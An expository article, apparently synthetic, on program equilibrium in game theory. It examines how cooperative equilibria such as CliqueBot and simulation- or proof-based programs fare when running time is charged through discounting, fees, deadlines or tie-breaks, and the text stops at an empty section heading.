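# Program equilibrium when running time has a price: which equilibria survive

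## Program games when computing is free

Program equilibrium is a game theory concept for games that people play through computer programs. Each player submits a program, each program receives the others' source code, and the programs then choose the actions. Since a program can make its action depend on what it reads, a player can in effect promise "I will cooperate if you do" in a form the other player can check. Many outcomes that are unstable when people play the game directly become stable this way. The usual theory treats reading and checking the code as free.

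The underlying games are ordinary ones, with a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each either cooperate or defect, and the only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect, even though both would do better if they cooperated. The payoffs below come from Lance Fortnow's *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (2008). Each cell lists Alice's payoff first.

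| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Alice defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Bob cooperates, Alice gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Bob defects, she gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better for her whatever Bob does, so it "strictly dominates" cooperating, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) puts it. The same is true for Bob. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, even though each player would get 3 instead of 1 if both cooperated.

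With these payoffs, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3. If Alice cooperates with probability p and Bob independently cooperates with probability q, Alice's expected payoff is 1 + 3q − p and Bob's is 1 + 3p − q.

### Submitting programs

A program game is built on an ordinary game, called the base game. Alice submits a program A and Bob a program B. Alice plays run(A, B), the action that A outputs when it receives the text of B, and Bob plays run(B, A). Each collects the base-game payoff for that pair of actions. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses the same set-up with slightly different notation. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the program game, in which neither player gains by submitting a different program.

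A constant program plays one action without reading anything. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the constant programs are CooperateBot and DefectBot. If players could submit only these, the program game would be the same as the base game. A pair of DefectBots is still an equilibrium in the full program game, because 1 is the most anyone can get against a program that always defects. Access to source code thus adds equilibria without removing mutual defection. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that every Nash equilibrium of the base game in which players don't randomise carries over to constant programs.

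The program that adds the good one is very short. It compares the opponent's source code with its own, cooperates if the two are identical, and defects otherwise. Several people found it independently. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, trace it to papers by Howard and McAfee from the 1980s, and gave it the name CliqueBot because it cooperates only with the clique of its own copies. In 2004 Tennenholtz, in *Program Equilibrium*, rediscovered it and coined the term in his title. His starting point was an old observation of John von Neumann's, that a computer program is a set of instructions and also a file, which other programs can read. (A program that refers to its own text may look circular. It isn't: Tennenholtz's language has a keyword for it, and in ordinary languages a standard trick called quining does the same job.)

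Suppose Alice and Bob both submit CliqueBot. The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If Alice switches to any other program, Bob's CliqueBot defects because the texts differ, whatever her new program does. She then gets 0 if her program cooperates and 1 if it defects, both worse than 3. The game is symmetric, so Bob can't gain by switching either, and the pair is an equilibrium.

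Alice can't get the payoff of 4 if Bob submits CliqueBot. She would have to defect while Bob's program cooperates, but CliqueBot cooperates only with a program whose text is identical to its own, and that program cooperates back. CliqueBot defects against every other program, even one that always cooperates. If Alice submits CooperateBot, she cooperates just as she would have by submitting CliqueBot, but Bob's program defects against her.

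### Tennenholtz's folk theorem

Text comparison can sustain other outcomes besides mutual cooperation. Tennenholtz proved that the payoffs reachable in program equilibrium are exactly those that are feasible and individually rational. Such results are called folk theorems, after a similar result about repeated games that game theorists knew for years before anyone published it.

Payoffs are feasible if the players can get them on average by each choosing an action, possibly at random and independently of the others. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, 3.5 for each player is not feasible. If the players cooperate with probabilities p and q, their average payoffs add up to 2 + 2p + 2q, which is at most 6, while 3.5 each adds up to 7.

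Individual rationality sets a floor under each player. The floor is the minimax value: the lowest payoff the others can hold a player to when they commit first and the player responds as well as possible. In symbols, player i's floor is

v_i = min over the others' randomised actions s of (max over i's own actions a of u_i(a, s)).

If Bob commits to cooperating with probability q, Alice's best response is to defect, which gives her 1 + 3q. Bob can hold her to 1 by choosing q = 0, so her minimax value is 1, and so is Bob's. Payoffs are individually rational when every player gets at least their minimax value.

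Players can receive very unequal payoffs in a program equilibrium. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, an interview with Daniel Filan, Oesterheld, a game theorist, describes an equilibrium in which one player cooperates 60% of the time and the other always does. If Alice is the 60% player, then with the payoffs used here she gets 1 + 3 − 0.6 = 3.4 and Bob gets 1 + 1.8 − 1 = 1.8. If the programs defect against any change of text, Bob would get at most 1 by deviating, so he has no reason to switch programs.

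Text comparison can support an outcome in which the two players act differently, even though their texts must be the same, because Tennenholtz's construction writes every player's instructions into one text. The program contains a list of the players' intended strategies and a table of the strategies they use to hold any given deviator to the minimax value. It also has access to an index identifying its owner. When it runs, it compares the others' programs with its own. If they all match, it plays its owner's strategy from the list. If one differs, it plays its owner's part in punishing the player who submitted it. For example, Alice and Bob submit the same file, which has Alice cooperate with probability 0.6 and Bob with probability 1.

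If Alice cooperates with probability p while Bob always cooperates, Bob's expected payoff is 3p. At p = 1/3 he gets 1, which is what DefectBot guarantees him against any program. He then gains nothing by switching to DefectBot, so the outcome can still be a Nash equilibrium. Below 1/3 he does better by switching, so no equilibrium has Alice always defecting and Bob always cooperating. The same reasoning proves the other half of the theorem, at least for two players. A program that ignores its opponent and randomises in the right proportions guarantees its owner the minimax value, so no equilibrium can give either player less.

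In this Prisoner's Dilemma, the pairs of payoffs that pass both tests fill two thirds of the area of all feasible pairs. The theorem shows which payoffs players could sustain if they had already settled on a program text, but it gives no reason to expect one equilibrium over another.

Tennenholtz's folk theorem assumes that players randomise independently, a restriction that later work lifted. It makes no difference for the payoffs above, because of their simple cost-and-gift structure, but it does in other games. Suppose Alice and Bob want to meet at one of two places. Alice gets 2 and Bob gets 1 at the place she prefers, Alice gets 1 and Bob gets 2 at the place he prefers, and both get nothing if they miss each other. If they chose the place by a shared coin toss, each would get 1.5 on average. They can't both achieve this by randomising independently, because they would sometimes miss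 each other. As Fortnow recounts, Kalai, Kalai, Lehrer and Samet extended the folk theorem to such correlated play.

### Programs that run each other

CliqueBot does not use what its opponent would do, even though it has the opponent's code. The obvious improvement is a program that runs the opponent's program, with its own code as the input, and copies the result. This program cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot, and it does not require the two programs' texts to match.

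However, two such programs cannot play each other. Alice's program starts by running Bob's, which starts by running Alice's, and so on. No call ever returns, so neither program outputs an action. Without a pair of actions, the base game assigns no payoffs, so a "program game" that contains these two programs isn't properly defined.

Tennenholtz avoided the problem by restricting the language. His programs can assign values to variables, compare things, branch with if-then-else, and play an action, but they cannot loop or execute another program. Every path through such a program ends in an action, which anyone can confirm by checking the branches. He remarks that richer languages would also work, provided that programs halt whatever program they face. The drawback of his restriction is that a program can treat its opponent's program only as a file, and without loops it can check little more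 than whether that file is identical to its own.

Duclaux and colleagues require only that the permitted programs be "mutually halting", meaning that any program in the set, given any other as input, finishes and outputs an action. This allows programs that do substantial computation on their opponents' code, as long as the computation ends. Fortnow admits arbitrary programs and discourages those that never halt by lowering a player's payoff as its program runs longer.

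### Three ways of examining an opponent

Researchers looked for such programs because text comparison, though it supports many equilibria, is very fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of a comment added to the code, which doesn't change what the program does but makes the original defect against the commented version. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld adds the examples of an extra space and of a player who writes "if the programs differ, defect, else cooperate" where the other wrote the condition the other way round. Two players who both want to cooperate then get 1 each because their texts don't match. The program could instead be given a list of acceptable texts, but Barasz and colleagues object that someone must then work out beforehand who belongs on it. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, calls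 the copy-checking equilibrium "unlikely to be realized in practice". That seems right for programs written by strangers, but it is less of a worry for players who can talk first and exchange a file.

There are three families of program. Text-comparing programs, of which CliqueBot is the standard example, decide by checking the opponent's source code against a fixed text.

Simulation-based programs run the opponent's program and respond to its output, as the naive copier does. Oesterheld's version cooperates outright with some small probability and otherwise runs the opponent and copies its output. The small chance of cooperating outright lets a chain of mutual simulations end. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) count it as an advantage of the approach that two programs that act the same get the same treatment, even if their code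 differs.

Proof-based programs search for a formal proof about what the opponent will do. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, define one called DUPOC, for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation", which looks for a proof of at most k characters that the opponent will cooperate with it. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, DUPOC never cooperates with a defector. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that two copies with a large enough k do cooperate, even though each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will. This approach is weak against opaque opponents, since Cooper and colleagues note that it may be impossible to prove anything about the output of, say, a large neural network.

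*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that the two newer families are also compatible with each other. If one player submits the simulation-based program and the other a proof-based one, the pair is still a cooperative equilibrium. CliqueBot can't be part of such a mixed pair, because it cooperates only with programs whose text is identical to its own.

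### What the theorem takes for granted

The three families do very different amounts of work before they act. CliqueBot reads one file. A simulator runs another program, which may run further programs in turn. DUPOC, as Critch and colleagues write it out, tries strings in alphabetical order up to its length limit and checks whether each one is a proof. In the program game as defined above, a player's payoff depends only on the two actions, so a program that runs for a century before cooperating gets the same 3 as one that cooperates at once.

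Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, observe that traditional game theory treats computation as "costless", meaning that players may do any amount of it without affecting their utility. This assumption matters more than usual for program equilibrium, because the equilibria depend on checks that always give the same result in equilibrium. Two CliqueBots compare their texts on every run and always find a match, so they never carry out the punishment. If running time has even a tiny price, each player pays for an answer already known, while a constant program that plays the same action would cost almost nothing. The opponent's program would detect and punish a switch to the constant program in some cases but not others, so the question is which of the folk theorem's equilibria survive when running time has a price.

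## Choosing how to charge for running time

The literature uses four methods to charge for running time, each combining a player's base-game payoff u with the number of steps t that the player's program ran. Discounting multiplies the payoff by δ^t, with δ slightly below 1. An additive fee subtracts an amount for the computation, in the simplest case c per step. A hard limit leaves the payoff unchanged up to T steps and removes it after that. A tie-break never changes the payoff, but a player who can get the same payoff from two programs prefers the one that runs for fewer steps.

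| Charge | What the player gets | Small t | Large t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting | δ^t · u | loses a share of about (1 − δ) · t | shrinks exponentially towards 0 |
| Additive fee | u − c · t | loses c · t | keeps falling, below 0 |
| Hard limit | u if t ≤ T, otherwise 0 | loses nothing | loses everything once t passes T |
| Tie-break | u; between equal payoffs, smaller t wins | loses nothing | loses nothing |

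### Fortnow's payoff rule

Fortnow allows programs that may never halt, so his rule must give a payoff for every pair of programs. He assumes that no base-game payoff is negative. Suppose Alice's program outputs action a after t_A steps and Bob's outputs b after t_B steps.

- If both programs output an action, Alice gets δ^(t_A) · u_A(a, b) and Bob gets δ^(t_B) · u_B(a, b).
- If Alice's program outputs an action and Bob's never does, Bob gets 0. Alice gets δ^(t_A) times the highest payoff that a could bring her against any action of Bob's. The same holds with the names swapped.
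- If neither program outputs an action, both players get 0.

A program that stops but prints something other than an action counts as one that never halts.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a program that quickly defects against one that runs forever earns its owner almost 4, and one that quickly cooperates earns almost 3. Two naive copiers run each other without end, so under this rule their owners get 0 each. Alice would do better with DefectBot, since Bob's copier would then halt and defect, and she would get almost 1. The pair of copiers is therefore not an equilibrium, and nobody has to ban such programs from the game.

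Alice's payoff is discounted for her own program's running time, not Bob's. Fortnow says his results also hold with δ^(t_A + t_B) or δ^max(t_A, t_B), but he doesn't want to punish one player because the other's program was slow. Fortnow and Santhanam (2009), in *Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time*, add that a player who has finished can use the remaining time for something else. This argument is convincing if running time matters because it ties up a computer, but less so if the payoff itself arrives late, as when a contract pays out only after both programs have answered. Discounting for joint time would also give Bob's program a new way to hurt Alice, since it could lower her payoff just by running longer.

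### Short and long runs

Fortnow suggests a δ of about 1 − 10⁻¹². A million steps then reduce the payoff by a millionth, and a billion steps reduce it by a thousandth. After 10¹² steps 37% of the payoff is left, and after 10¹³ steps about one part in 22,000. In general, if ε = 1 − δ, δ^t is close to 1 − εt when εt is small, and close to e^(−εt) when t is large.

An additive fee of c = εu per step would have almost the same effect at first, but it would reduce the player's net payoff to zero after 10¹² steps and to −u after twice as many. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, give a waiting taxi and a consultation with a lawyer as everyday cases of a fixed cost per unit of time. They treat linear cost as an approximation for short times and small costs, since utilities have a finite range and can't fall forever.

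Discounting also multiplies the payoff by the same factor, δ^r, for any r extra steps, however long the program has already been running. Fortnow and Santhanam think the discount curve fits how people value time, because waiting two seconds instead of one hardly matters, while waiting 20 minutes instead of ten is annoying. That comparison doesn't favour discounting over a fee, because both reduce the payoff more for ten extra minutes than for one extra second.

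### Where zero lies

When payoffs are negative, Fortnow's rule rewards longer running times instead of penalizing them. In Halpern and Pass's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection gives each player −3. Multiplying −3 by δ^t brings it closer to 0 as t grows, so both players would want slower programs, and a program that never halted would do better still. Fortnow and Santhanam find it natural that people put off bad outcomes, but they use only positive payoffs, which guarantee that every program in an equilibrium halts. Fortnow also allows payoffs of zero. Cooperating with a defector gives 0 in the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, so it is no better than running forever. In chess, he gives the loser 1 so that losing is better than playing on indefinitely.

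Adding a large enough constant to every payoff removes negative payoffs, but under discounting it can also change what players do. In ordinary game theory it would not, because only the differences between a player's own payoffs matter. Suppose Alice can get 3 from a computation that reduces her payoff by 10%, or 1 from a program that computes almost nothing. She computes, because 2.7 is more than 1. If every payoff in the game rises by 100, computing gives her 92.7 and not computing gives her 101, so she stops, even though the computation still raises her base-game payoff by 2. With an additive fee of 0.3 she would compute in both games, getting 2.7 instead of 1 in the original and 102.7 instead of 101 in the new one.

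Adding a constant to every payoff can change comparisons under discounting but not under a fee. Multiplying every payoff by ten leaves discounted comparisons the same but makes a fee of c matter only a tenth as much. An analyst who discounts therefore has to know what a payoff of zero represents, and one who charges a fee has to know what computation costs in the game's payoff units.

### What the fee is for

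In *An Approach to Bounded Rationality*, Ben-Sasson, Kalai and Kalai write player i's net payoff as p_i(s) − c_i(s_i), where the payoff p_i depends on everyone's strategies and the cost c_i depends only on i's own. In their example, two people play computer chess for $100,000, and each chooses between a $10,000 program and a better $50,000 one. The better program raises White's chance of winning by 38 percentage points and Black's by 42, whichever program the other player buys. Since it costs $40,000 more, Black buys it and White doesn't. Black then wins 87% of the time, although White has the advantage when both use the same program.

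This kind of fee suits a purchase price but not running time. Ben-Sasson and colleagues exclude the case of players who rent computers and pay for actual use, because that cost depends on what the opponent chose. Running time in a program game usually depends on the opponent's program too. A program that compares texts can stop at the first character that differs, so it runs longer against its own copy than against a different program, and a simulation takes about as long as the program it runs. A fee of c per step therefore comes to c · t(A, B), where the running time t depends on both programs. Halpern and Pass's framework allows this, since its measure of cost depends on the machine and its input, and in a program game the input is the opponent's code.

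*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) sets a flat price for simulating another player. One player may pay c to learn what the other will do and then choose the best response. In the paper's main example, Alice pays a programmer $7,000 to test an AI assistant before she trusts it with her savings. A flat price is reasonable for an audit, but it gives players no reason to prefer a quick simulation to a slow one.

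### Deadlines

Fortnow objects to hard limits because people who are happy with an answer after one hour are not miserable if it takes 61 minutes, a point he also made in a blog post called *Discounted Time* (2008). Fortnow and Santhanam make the same objection with a player who has 100 seconds to factor a number and needs 101. They also dislike that the limit comes from outside the game. The theorist has to pick the limit T, and the result may depend on that choice. Under discounting, players stop computing when further computation is no longer worth the delay.

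Some games have deadlines, though, and a smooth discount would misdescribe a tournament that disqualifies slow programs. Duclaux and colleagues instead limit the length of the proofs that a program may search for, and they charge nothing below that limit.

Discounting is equivalent to one kind of uncertain deadline, which Russell and Subramanian also define and call a stochastic deadline. Suppose the deadline arrives at each step with probability 1 − δ, and a late answer earns nothing. A program that needs t steps finishes in time with probability δ^t, so its expected payoff is δ^t · u, the same as its discounted payoff. Discounting therefore also fits players who don't mind waiting but could lose the opportunity at any moment.

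Charges can also take mixed forms. In one of Halpern and Pass's examples, the first 10,000 steps are free and the rest cost something. A reader of Fortnow's post pointed to "soft deadlines" in databases and real-time systems, where an answer keeps its full value until the deadline and then gradually loses it.

### Breaking ties

The tie-break comes from Rubinstein's *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1986), in which players choose simple machines to play a game repeatedly. Rubinstein imagines a small fee for each of a machine's internal states, then makes the fee infinitesimal, so players care about their payoff first and about machine size only when payoffs are equal. He chose this extreme mainly for simplicity, as an approximation to fees that are small relative to the payoffs.

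The same idea works for program games if we count steps instead of states, and it doesn't require choosing a discount factor δ or a fee per step c. If an equilibrium fails because a program that runs in fewer steps earns the same base-game payoff, it also fails under any positive fee per step, and under discounting if that payoff is positive.

The drawback of the tie-break is that a player ignores the size of a machine whenever a larger one raises the payoff at all. Hernández and Solan (2014), in *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium*, point out that such a player would switch to a far more complex strategy to gain one cent. With a fee of c per state, however small, some machines are too large to be worth using. Hernández and Solan construct equilibria that rely on this limit, in which players randomise over machines. The construction fails under the tie-break because a player can use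 a machine large enough to exploit it. They leave open which payoffs the tie-break allows when players randomise, so an analyst can't assume that it can safely replace a tiny fee.

In *Bounded Rationality, Strategy Simplification, and Equilibrium*, Chen (2010) proposes a more cautious tie-break. Players simplify only if the result is still a Nash equilibrium, so they keep a threat that complicates their strategy if dropping it would tempt the other player to deviate. Chen calls the outcome a lean equilibrium. This concept may describe careful people well, but unlike Rubinstein's version, it requires them to think one move further than Nash equilibrium does.

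### Patience and computer speed

Economists discount because people prefer a dollar today to a dollar next year. Steps are not seconds, however, so Fortnow and Santhanam read δ as a measure of computer speed as well as patience. Suppose two players are equally impatient, and each one's payoff halves with every second of waiting. One has a computer that runs 10⁶ operations a second, the other has one that runs 10¹². In the notation used here, the first player's δ is roughly 1 − 10⁻⁶ and the second's is roughly 1 − 10⁻¹². (Fortnow and Santhanam write the discount factor as 1 − δ, so their δ is the small number.)

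A check that takes a billion steps would keep the slower computer busy for 1,000 seconds, and its owner's payoff would halve a thousand times. The faster computer would need a thousandth of a second, and its owner would lose 0.07% of the payoff. Fortnow's program game has a single δ for both players, which hides such differences. Fortnow and Santhanam let the rates differ, partly because computers are unequal and partly because players can have different roles. In a cryptographic protocol, for example, it makes sense to model the attacker as more patient than the honest users.

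Knowing the computer's speed also helps in judging whether a proposed δ is realistic. At a billion steps a second, Fortnow's δ of 1 − 10⁻¹² leaves 37% of the payoff after about 17 minutes. Someone who loses only 5% of the value by waiting a year would have a δ of about 1 − 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁸ on the same computer. The dollar-next-year argument therefore supports a far smaller charge than Fortnow's, which needs some other justification, such as a real risk that the opportunity will disappear.

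The exact form of the discount curve may matter less than its steepness. Fortnow and Santhanam report that their main results also hold under hyperbolic discounting, in which people become relatively more patient about longer delays. But the programs in their games don't read each other's source code, so this is only weak evidence about program equilibrium.

### Time, memory and length

An analyst could also charge for a program's memory use or the length of its text. Halpern and Pass's measure of complexity can represent running time, memory, length or a mixture of them. A short program that uses little memory can still run for a very long time. For example, a program that counts from 1 to 10³⁰ and then cooperates fits on one line and needs about 100 bits of memory for its counter, but at a billion steps a second it would take some 30 trillion years.

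A program can also be long and fast. Fortnow and Santhanam compare two ways of factoring a number. A short program can try one divisor after another, which takes very long if the number is large. A program that contains a table of numbers and their factors can answer about as quickly as it can read the number, but the table grows exponentially with the number of digits. If players are charged only for running time, the program with the table does better, even if nobody could ever build it. As one remedy, they suggest limiting the size of the programs a player can switch to.

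For program equilibria, the difference matters most for threats. Rubinstein's fee applies to every state a machine keeps, even those it never uses. A charge for length likewise covers every line, so a player who submits CliqueBot pays for the instruction to defect against strangers even if it never meets one. A charge for time covers only the steps the program takes. The player still pays for comparing the texts, but a punishment that would take a year to compute costs nothing as long as nobody deviates. Chen studies measures of memory that exclude the states used for threats, which makes charging for memory more like charging for time. Length still affects running time, because CliqueBot must read the whole text to confirm that it matches.

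These charges cover running or keeping a program, not the work of finding a better one. Rubinstein leaves that work out. Halpern and Pass also omit it from their basic model, but they show how to add it. If the equilibrium program is free to download and any other program takes effort to write, players may stay with it even though another would do slightly better. They might therefore keep a check that lowers their payoff by a millionth if the better program is hard to write. They are less likely to keep it if the better program is a constant one, which anyone can write in a line.

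## Testing whether a player can drop the check

Suppose someone proposes program A for Alice and program B for Bob as an equilibrium of a game in which running time has a price. Alice might do better with a faster program that plays the same action without examining Bob's program. The following test shows whether she would, and the pair has to pass it for Bob as well.

1. Run A and B on each other. Record the action each program plays and the number of steps it takes. Those steps are the program's on-path cost, the computation it performs when both players stick to the proposal.
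2. Find the cheapest program that plays the same action as A. This is normally a constant program.
3. Run B on the cheaper program. If B plays the same action as before, Alice gets the same base-game payoff for less computation. She will switch at any positive price, so the pair is not an equilibrium.
4. If B plays a different action, compare what Alice would lose from that change with what she would save on computation.

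The pair must also survive the deviations that matter when computing is free, in which Alice switches to a different action.

Step 4 is necessary because a punishment doesn't always hurt. Fortnow gives an example with these payoffs, Alice's first:

| | Bob plays L | Bob plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Alice plays U | 1, 5 | 1, 4 |
| Alice plays D | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the players use text-comparing programs that play U and L half the time and D and R the other half. Alice always gets 1, and Bob gets 3 on average. If Alice instead submits a program that always plays U, Bob's program detects the different text and plays the action that is worst for her. But U gives her 1 in both columns, so she still gets 1 and saves the computing time. Fortnow shows that under discounting no program equilibrium of this game gives payoffs close to 1 and 3.

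### Programs that respond only to actions

The robust programs, which ignore how the opponent's code is worded, do badly on this test. Two copies of Oesterheld's simulation-based program cooperate with each other. If Alice replaces hers with CooperateBot, Bob's program runs CooperateBot, finds that it cooperates, and still cooperates. Alice now uses less running time because her program no longer runs simulations, so the pair fails at step 3. Two copies of DUPOC fail in the same way, because DUPOC can easily prove that CooperateBot cooperates.

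Cooper and colleagues count it as an advantage that programs that act alike are treated equally. This becomes a weakness when running time lowers a player's payoff, because a player can switch to a faster program that acts the same and still be treated the same way.

The same thing happens with any program that responds only to the action its opponent takes against it. The derivation, which is short enough to check by hand, assumes that neither the players nor their programs randomise, that a constant program is the fastest way to play an action, and that all constant programs run equally fast. Under discounting, it also needs positive payoffs, because discounting doesn't reduce a payoff of zero.

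Suppose that A and B are in equilibrium, that A plays a and B plays b, and that A responds only to the action its opponent takes.

- Bob could submit the constant program for b. A's opponent would still play b, so A would still play a, and Bob would get the same base-game payoff at the lowest possible cost. In an equilibrium Bob can't gain by switching, so B must already be a constant program.
- Alice therefore faces a program that plays b whatever she submits, and she gains nothing by examining it. Her best choice is the constant program for the action that pays her most against b, so A must be a constant program too.
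- Two constant programs are in equilibrium only if a is a best reply to b and b is a best reply to a. The outcome is therefore a Nash equilibrium of the base game.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this leaves mutual defection as the only equilibrium. The result holds even if just one of the two programs responds only to actions, so Bob can't sustain cooperation by submitting a text-comparing or proof-based program against Alice's simulator.

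The assumption about constant programs is usually safe, but a platform's rules could break it. If the platform loads the opponent's file for every program and charges for doing so, a player saves less by ignoring the file. If it rejects constant programs, players must find the cheapest program it accepts. Duclaux and colleagues rule out the second case by assuming that players may submit any constant program.

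Cooper and colleagues have an example in which the collapse would hurt both players. Alice receives $3, which she can keep or send to Bob. If she sends it, it doubles to $6, and Bob either keeps everything or returns $4. When computing is free, the players can sustain the trusting outcome. Bob submits a constant program that returns $4, and Alice's program runs Bob's twice and sends the money only if it returns $4 both times. Alice gets $4 and Bob gets $2. (One run would not be enough, because Bob's program could randomise. By keeping everything a quarter of the time, it would earn him $2.25 on average.)

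If running time has a price, Alice does better by sending the money without running anything, because Bob's constant program returns $4 anyway. Bob then does better by keeping all $6. In the only pure Nash equilibrium of the base game, Alice keeps her $3 and Bob gets nothing.

Something similar could happen gradually in a population. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations in which computing is free and programs with above-average payoffs become more common. In most runs, DUPOC ended up coexisting with CooperateBot and a program called TitForTatBot. All three cooperate with one another, so they earned the same. If running time had a price, CooperateBot would earn the most of the three, and DefectBot can invade a population of CooperateBots.

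### Paying to watch a first mover

Economists found the same collapse in games where one player moves before the other. Vardy (2004), in *The value of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs*, studied a follower who has to pay to see what the leader did. According to the summary in Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, any fee, however small, destroys the leader's advantage in every pure-strategy equilibrium.

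Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer use an example with two firms that choose how much to produce. The leader's payoff comes first:

| | Follower produces the normal amount | Follower produces less |
|---|---|---|
| Leader produces the normal amount | 6, 6 | 10, 4 |
| Leader produces more | 4, 1 | 7, 2 |

If the follower can see the leader's choice for free, the leader produces more and the follower responds by producing less, so the leader gets 7 and the follower gets 2. If looking costs the follower a cent, a follower who is sure that the leader will produce more learns nothing by looking, so it saves the cent and produces less. But then the leader would do better to produce the normal amount and get 10. In the only remaining pure equilibrium, both firms produce the normal amount, as they would if the follower could not look. Morgan and Vardy (2013) extend the result to many standard models of competition.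 The follower now gets 6 instead of 2, so a price on checking doesn't always hurt the player who would have to pay it.

Kovařík and colleagues express the same idea through the value of information, which is the payoff a player would get by learning the other's action before choosing, minus the best payoff the player can get without knowing it. If the other player always plays the same action, this value is zero, so a check isn't worth any positive price. A check can be worth its price only if the other player's action varies, which is why simulation with a price leads to mixed equilibria.

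### How slow CliqueBot can be

CliqueBot passes the test. If Alice deletes the comparison, her program becomes CooperateBot, Bob's program defects against it, and she gets 0 instead of 3. No other shortcut helps her, because Bob's program cooperates with only one exact text, and that text includes the comparison.

Her best alternative is DefectBot, which earns 1 and takes almost no time. She therefore keeps CliqueBot as long as 3δ^t ≥ 1, where t is the number of extra steps it takes. In general, if a player gets u in equilibrium and at most v by deviating to a program that runs almost instantly, the limit under discounting is

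t ≤ ln(u/v) / (−ln δ).

The table gives the limits for the Prisoner's Dilemma, with δ = 1 − 10⁻¹² for discounting. c is the total additive fee for the comparison. The times assume a billion steps a second.

| Charge | Payoffs | Alice keeps CliqueBot if | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting | original | 3δ^t ≥ 1 | 1.1 × 10¹² steps, or 18 minutes |
| Discounting | 100 added to each | 103δ^t ≥ 101 | 2 × 10¹⁰ steps, or 20 seconds |
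| Additive fee | original | 3 − c ≥ 1 | c ≤ 2 |
| Additive fee | 100 added to each | 103 − c ≥ 101 | c ≤ 2 |

Under discounting, adding 100 to every payoff reduces the limit by a factor of 56, because 103 is only about 2% more than 101, while 3 is three times 1.

A program that only compares texts stays well within both limits. If a comparison takes ten steps per character, a file of 1,000 characters takes 10,000 steps. With the original payoffs, that lowers each player's payoff by about 3 × 10⁻⁸.

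When payoffs are unequal, the player who gets less tolerates fewer steps. If Alice cooperates 60% of the time and Bob always does, Alice gets 3.4 and tolerates up to 1.2 × 10¹² steps, while Bob gets 1.8 and tolerates only 5.9 × 10¹¹. If Alice cooperates 34% of the time, Bob gets 1.02 and his limit falls to 2 × 10¹⁰ steps. If she cooperates a third of the time, he would do just as well with DefectBot, so his limit is zero. Tennenholtz's theorem includes this last outcome, but it doesn't survive when running time has any price.

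### Punishments that nobody carries out

Bob is charged only for the steps his program runs, so he could threaten to have it spend 10¹³ steps computing the punishment that hurts Alice most if the texts differ. Carrying out that threat would use up nearly his whole payoff, but when the texts match, he is charged the same as if his program were written to punish at once.

Alice still has to take the punishment seriously, because Bob can't back down in a program game. He submits his program before it reads Alice's, and it then runs without him. In ordinary games with several moves, game theorists often dismiss a threat that would hurt the player who carries it out, since that player would back down when the time came. Kovařík and colleagues do the same in their model, where a player who simulates the other always makes the best reply to the result.

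Mistakes turn part of the off-path cost into an on-path cost. Suppose Alice submits a copy with a typing error 1% of the time. Bob's program then carries out its ruinous punishment 1% of the time, and his expected payoff falls from 3 to about 2.97. A program that defected at once would save him about 0.01. But Alice's program compares texts and would defect against him if he changed any part of his, so he keeps the expensive punishment.

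For programs that respond to actions, mistakes can make a check worth its price. Suppose Alice and Bob each submit one of Oesterheld's simulation-based programs, but 1% of the time Bob submits DefectBot by mistake. CooperateBot would earn Alice 0.99 × 3 = 2.97. A program that copies Bob's action would also earn her 1 whenever he defects, for a total of 2.98 (ignoring the small chance that it cooperates without simulating). Alice therefore keeps the simulation if it costs less than 0.01. At δ = 1 − 10⁻¹², that allows 3.4 × 10⁹ steps, or about three seconds, compared with 18 minutes for CliqueBot.

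If players sometimes make mistakes, a check is worth paying for only if it helps catch them. In the game with $3, suppose Bob occasionally submits, by mistake, a program that always keeps everything. Alice can detect this by running his program once, so she has no reason to pay for a second run. But if she runs it only once, Bob can profit by randomising, as shown above, and the equilibrium fails again.

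Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer think such doubts are nearly universal, because people are rarely certain about someone else's rationality, preferences or beliefs. They conclude that commitment keeps its value in practice. Morgan and Vardy reach a similar result for players who usually, but not always, choose the better action. These arguments show that the collapse depends on complete certainty about the other player. Whether a particular check is worth its running time still depends on how often the opponent errs and how much harm the error would do.

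It can also be enough that some players check. In Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer's example, suppose the follower sees the leader's choice for free with some probability and otherwise has to guess. If that probability is at least three quarters, the leader produces more even though some followers never look. The threshold is lower in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If a share r of Alice's opponents would detect and punish a defection and the rest would cooperate regardless, defecting earns her 4 − 3r on average. Once r reaches a third, that is no more than the 3 she gets by cooperating. But the opponents who check need some reason to continue, since each would save by stopping.

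### Checking part of the text

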